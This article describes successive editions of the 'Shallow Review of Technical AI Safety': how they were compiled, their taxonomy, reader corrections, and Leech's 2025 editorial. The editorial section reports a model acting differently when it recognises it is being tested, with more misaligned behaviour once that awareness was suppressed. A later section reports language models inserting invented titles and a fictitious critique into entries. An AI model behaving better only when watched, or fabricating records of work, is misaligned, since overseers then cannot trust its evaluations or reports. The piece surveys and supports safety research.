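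It was harder to settle what counted as a critique. The review had linked to remarks by Adam Gleave, a researcher at the nonprofit FAR, about guaranteed safe AI, the plan to let AI systems take only actions that come with a proof of safety. Gleave doubted that the ambitious versions were feasible and thought some of the more practical work avoided the hard parts of the problem. A commenter wanted the link removed because Gleave gave no reasons for either view. One author kept it, since it came from "someone contributing to the project", and recorded the objection in a footnote. This was a sensible compromise, because an informed person's doubt is worth knowing about, but a reader who sees only a name in the critiques field might expect an argument.

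The 2024 list still cited Nate Soares's summary as a critique, and a commenter pasted the same correction that had appeared under the 2023 edition. The authors had saved time by reusing the old list, but they had also carried over its mistakes.

The entry on QACI, a proposal to have an AI system work out its own objective from a formal definition, lost its link to a critique. A reader had reported that the link no longer opened and that the critique's author seemed to have deleted it. The entry now reads "none found", so later readers can't tell from it that a critique once existed.

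Readers also questioned the review's graveyard, its list of inactive agendas, which included the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team". One asked whether the team itself had ended, since press reports said that OpenAI had dissolved it and its leaders had left. An author replied that related work seemed to continue under another team at OpenAI, and that the agenda was still active elsewhere. The reader accepted the second point. A single list of inactive agendas had no good way to show what had happened separately to the name, the team and the research.

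One commenter wanted the review to become a living document. The commenter thought it was inefficient for people to post comments and the authors to then edit the post, and that the spreadsheet was not very visible. The commenter suggested a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing and jointly editing code and text, where researchers could propose changes to their own entries and everyone could see the history. This would have worked for Byrnes's missing entry and Altair's corrections, because the researchers knew the facts better than the compilers did. It would have been less useful in the dispute over Gleave, since researchers who control their own entries have a reason to leave out criticism, and someone independent would still have to decide what stays.

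## The 2025 edition: machine-assisted collection, a new taxonomy and false entries

The third edition covers work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. The team began much as before, saving links through the year, skimming papers and drafting a list of agendas from the previous edition. After they had saved about 300 links and the number was growing fast, they wrote software to do the collecting and used language models to help sort the results. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work.

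### Collecting and sorting the links

The software gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a term academics use instead of "alignment") in its title or abstract. It also gathered all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts about AI. The review also drew on other people's link collections, several conference pages and a less systematic search of a year's Twitter posts. These sources cover far more than Leech's 2023 criterion, which was having heard of the work. They could still miss a university group that uses none of the three terms and has nobody among the 120 researchers.

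A language model then discarded links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas. The authors found that it systematically left things out. They set the filter to discard cautiously, checked and reclassified the remaining links by hand, and added many more that they knew of. Checking the remaining links could not recover papers that the filter had already discarded. The authors warn that a paper or researcher's absence "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

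They divided about 70 agendas among themselves, at two hours each (about 140 hours in total), and split or merged many as they went. For most of the agendas that seemed to have produced nothing, they asked the people involved whether they had missed any output. They then sought comments from the ten friends and fifty specialists. The post thanks 34 people by name but doesn't give the number of specialists who replied.

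To find criticism, the authors looked at posts and papers that linked to or cited the work. They still called their coverage of critiques "likely severely lacking", partly because technical critiques are rare.

*Methodology*, a page on the edition's new website, gives three figures for the raw collection, "2000+" links, over 3,000 and 3,300. It also gives two figures for the links that the authors kept, "about 700" and "~800". The smaller figure may cover only links from the automated collection and leave out manual additions, but the authors don't explain the difference.

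They also tried to build the taxonomy with AI, both by asking a model to revise the list of agendas to fit the papers and by using automated clustering, which groups texts by similarity. Neither worked well, and people drew up the final categories. One likely reason is that an agenda depends partly on who works with whom and what they hope to achieve, which a paper's text often doesn't show.

### Eight groups

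The 2025 edition has eight top-level groups. The counts below are sums of the figures shown beside the individual entries.

| Group | What it covers | Entries | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Profiles of large AI companies | 5 | 54 |
| Black-box safety | A model's visible behaviour | 25 | 222 |
| White-box safety | A model's internal computation | 14 | 202 |
| Safety by construction | Designs meant to give assurances about a system's outputs | 3 | 13 |
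| Make AI solve it | Models that supervise or explain other models | 5 | 25 |
| Theory | Mathematical and conceptual work | 9 | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | Many AI systems, people and institutions together | 6 | 62 |
| Evals | Tests of what models can do and tend to do | 12 | 183 |

The 2024 edition listed the companies under "miscellaneous". Each now has a profile with its legal structure, safety teams, risk management framework and any public alignment plan. OpenAI's profile gives the plan as "None" and links to one employee's personal views. A comparison of the five companies estimates that safety staff make up less than 5 percent of the workforce at the highest-ranked company and less than 1 percent at the lowest. The group also has short notes on Chinese companies, but these mostly rate how good the models are, which has little to do with the review's subject.

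The review used to divide work mainly into understanding models and controlling them, which suited interpretability poorly. The new division between black-box and white-box methods mostly avoids this problem because it depends on what researchers look at, not why. But *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* includes an agenda called "steering", which changes a model's internal representations while it runs. The white-box group includes "activation engineering", which does nearly the same thing, so the overlap from 2023 remains.

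### What became of Timaeus

The authors described the new agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". For example, Timaeus had its own entry in the first two editions. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, it is listed first under "learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", an agenda with 14 outputs and an estimated 10 to 50 full-time equivalents. The theory of change is recognisably the same as in 2023, but the target case has changed from pessimistic to worst-case.

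A newcomer interested in how networks develop can now see that people outside Timaeus also work on it. The outputs include a study of how learning dynamics affect generalisation in reasoning, whose first author, Katie Kang, is not among the names in the entry. But Timaeus is harder to follow, because the headcount covers everyone in the agenda and some related work is listed elsewhere. For example, George Wang is one of the agenda's listed names, but Wang's *Embryology of a Language Model* is under "representation structure and geometry".

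The change is only partial. Steven Byrnes is still the only person named under "brainlike-AGI safety", and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda keeps its own entry. Both methods are so closely tied to one person or a small group that a more general heading would probably hide them.

The third edition also stopped collecting funding figures. Timaeus's entry listed $700,050 in 2024 and now names only three funders, without amounts. A few other entries still give amounts, such as "more than $1 million" for emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in general. Some entries name Open Philanthropy and others Coefficient Giving, its new name, so a reader who didn't know about the change would count one funder as two.

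### How many agendas address each problem

The 2025 edition kept the 2024 labels, including davidad's orthodox problems, and the website now counts the agendas under each one. *Orthodox Problems* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) lists 29 agendas that address goals failing to carry over to new situations, 26 that address a superintelligence's ability to fool its supervisors, and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying fragile human values. Only 6 address corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and shutdown.

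All six are in the theory and multi-agent groups. No agenda for training, monitoring or interpreting current models has the corrigibility tag, although some of that work could plausibly help. For instance, a model that follows instructions more reliably might also be easier to shut down.

The count for problem 6, about plans too complex for people to understand, is zero. The 2024 edition left that problem out of its tags, so the zero may only mean that the 2025 edition did too. The tags are also guesses about what an agenda could achieve if it succeeded, and each agenda counts once whatever its size. Iterative alignment, which has the largest headcount in the review, has no problem tag in the post. The counts are therefore a reasonable guide to which problems researchers mention or imply in their plans, but not to how much work goes into each.

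### Did the field quadruple?

The "Shallow Review" puts the number of links at about 200 in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. It explains the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown," and estimates that the field grows by about 20 percent a year.

At 20 percent growth a year, 200 links would have become 288 after two years, an increase of 88. The actual increase was 600. By this calculation, about 85 percent of the rise came from something else, most likely the wider search.

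The calculation assumes that links grow as fast as the field, which may be wrong. The Shallow Review doesn't define what grows by 20 percent. If the figure refers to people, the number of papers could have risen much faster, because each researcher may be publishing more. The number of links can also grow without new work, because some outputs are listed more than once. A paper on emergent misalignment by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI appears in four places in the 2025 edition, and the red-teaming entry lists two of its outputs twice.

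The review's headcounts can't settle the matter. The estimate for iterative alignment was more than 1,000 people in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. It is more likely that the authors guessed differently in the two years than that the largest agenda lost half its people while the field grew. Running the 2025 search on papers from 2023 and 2024 would be a better test, and others could try it because the authors published their code and data.

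### The invented titles

One entry covers AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, especially ones that might make models both safer and more capable. A commenter from the company reported that all three titles listed as its outputs were invented, although the links led to real work. The only critique listed, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't seem to exist. Its web address contained "example-critique-neg-tax", which the commenter recognised as a placeholder written by a language model. The commenter didn't know how many other entries had the same problem.

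The authors then corrected the entry. It now lists the three real papers the commenter supplied, including one on language models' reports of subjective experience, and its critiques field is empty.

An apparently earlier version of the post, also from Arb Research, contains the same false titles and already mentions the request to fifty specialists, so the errors seem to have remained after the outside review. That is understandable if none of the specialists worked on this agenda, but opening any of the four links would have revealed the problem.

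Another reader asked how much of the post AI had written. The authors replied that they had written the review "entirely" themselves, and linked to their account of how they used language models. It is unclear whether they replied before or after the complaint about AE Studio. The account says they gave models one simple task at a time, such as extracting details from papers, sorting links or formatting the final text, and "closely watched and reviewed" the results. Their checks missed the invented critique in the AE Studio entry, which is hard to explain as an extraction error because there was no paper to extract it from.

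The commenter was right to worry about other entries. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the entry on synthetic data for alignment (AI-generated training material) credits six of its eight outputs to the wrong people. For example, it credits a paper on inoculation prompting, the technique of asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't spread, to Said Boulite and colleagues. Another entry correctly credits the paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. What appears to be an earlier version has the right authors for all six, so the mistakes were probably introduced late, perhaps during the automated formatting. They do less harm than an invented critique because readers can still find the papers by their real titles.

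Both kinds of error differ from those in the earlier editions. In 2023 and 2024, the people listed mostly corrected headcounts, funders and omissions, which were errors the compilers made because their information was incomplete or outdated. A language model can produce a complete and plausible entry with no factual basis, and a reader who doesn't know the agenda has no reason to doubt it.

### The editorial

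Leech published the year's editorial separately on 7 December 2025, as *AI in 2025: gestalt*. Its main claim is that AI had become "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful" than the year before. Leech thought models had improved more at what companies had specifically trained them for, such as coding and vision, than at everything else.

Leech guessed, with low confidence, that apparent progress came in equal parts from a real increase in general ability, test questions leaking into training data, training aimed at a small set of test examples, and training on a narrow set of useful tasks. If so, only a quarter of the apparent progress would carry over to tasks the models had not been trained on.

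Some of the evidence in *AI in 2025* points the other way. Progress in 2025 was as fast as ever or faster on the three broad measures of ability that Leech considered least untrustworthy. One of them, the length of software task that a model can complete, was doubling about every seven months. Leech did not find these results convincing enough, given how hard companies work to improve their scores.

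The evidence on usefulness was weaker. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, but most of them had less than 50 hours of practice with such tools. Leech thought the lasting lesson was that even skilled people misjudge how much AI helps them. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours, but the estimate relied on workers' own reports and year-old data. Leech also wrote that coding had clearly changed, especially for people with little skill, and reported starting to use language models for real tasks in 2025.

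The claim described AI at the end of 2025, and models have since become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

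Leech said the year's great discovery in safety was that bad behaviours are correlated in current models, and thought this was good news on balance. The review's entry on emergent misalignment suggests why. If bad behaviours go together, good ones may too, and researchers might be able to find what connects the good ones inside a model and strengthen it.

Leech was more worried about testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested 58 percent of the time, against 22 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal signals, its rate of misaligned behaviour in artificial tests rose from zero to between 1 and 9 percent. A model may therefore do well partly because it detects that it is being tested. This also matters for the catalogue, where evals are the third-largest group by outputs, with 183. Leech concluded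 that newer models misbehave less often but could do more harm when they do, and that researchers are less sure of both points than before. Leech wanted to give a single figure for how much safer or more dangerous AI had become that year, but could not.

### A fourth edition and its competitors

In the comments on the 2025 post, the authors wrote that they were considering updating the review continuously instead of once a year, as a reader of the 2024 edition had suggested. But the next step was another edition, which Leech offered to fund in full in a comment on Manifund, calling the review important for newcomers and for making sense of the field. Leech disclosed having run the past editions and said that neither Leech nor Arb Research would take any of the money.

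In a comment, Leech gave four developments as reasons for a new edition: "the return of theory, voluntary alignment, legal alignment, meta-models". The editorial had already suggested "voluntary alignment" as a name for methods that include treating models somewhat like people, for example by making deals with them or giving them a way out of a difficult situation. Leech didn't explain the other three in the comment.

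Leech acknowledged that anyone could now have AI produce a version of the review. But the AI taxonomy from the previous year's experiments had been "extremely lacklustre". Although it was worth trying again, Leech expected the team to redo much of the conceptual work by hand. The AE Studio errors are also a reason to have people check each link, which is slower but needs much less expertise than designing categories.

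The fourth edition will have more competition than the first did. The 2025 website listed 18 other reviews and taxonomies, including AE Studio's own guide to the field. Leech welcomed an online map of the "alignment landscape" and a forthcoming work called *1000 Years of AI Safety*, but did not see either as a replacement for the review.

One of the 18 has since been updated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, covers risk assessment and then the building of trustworthy systems, which it divides into specification, design and verification. It also sorts research priorities by policy area. That arrangement suits an official deciding what research to support, but someone who wants to know who is working on an idea still needs a catalogue like Leech's.

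As of early December 2026, the fourth edition does not appear to have been published. It isn't late yet, since the previous two came out in December.
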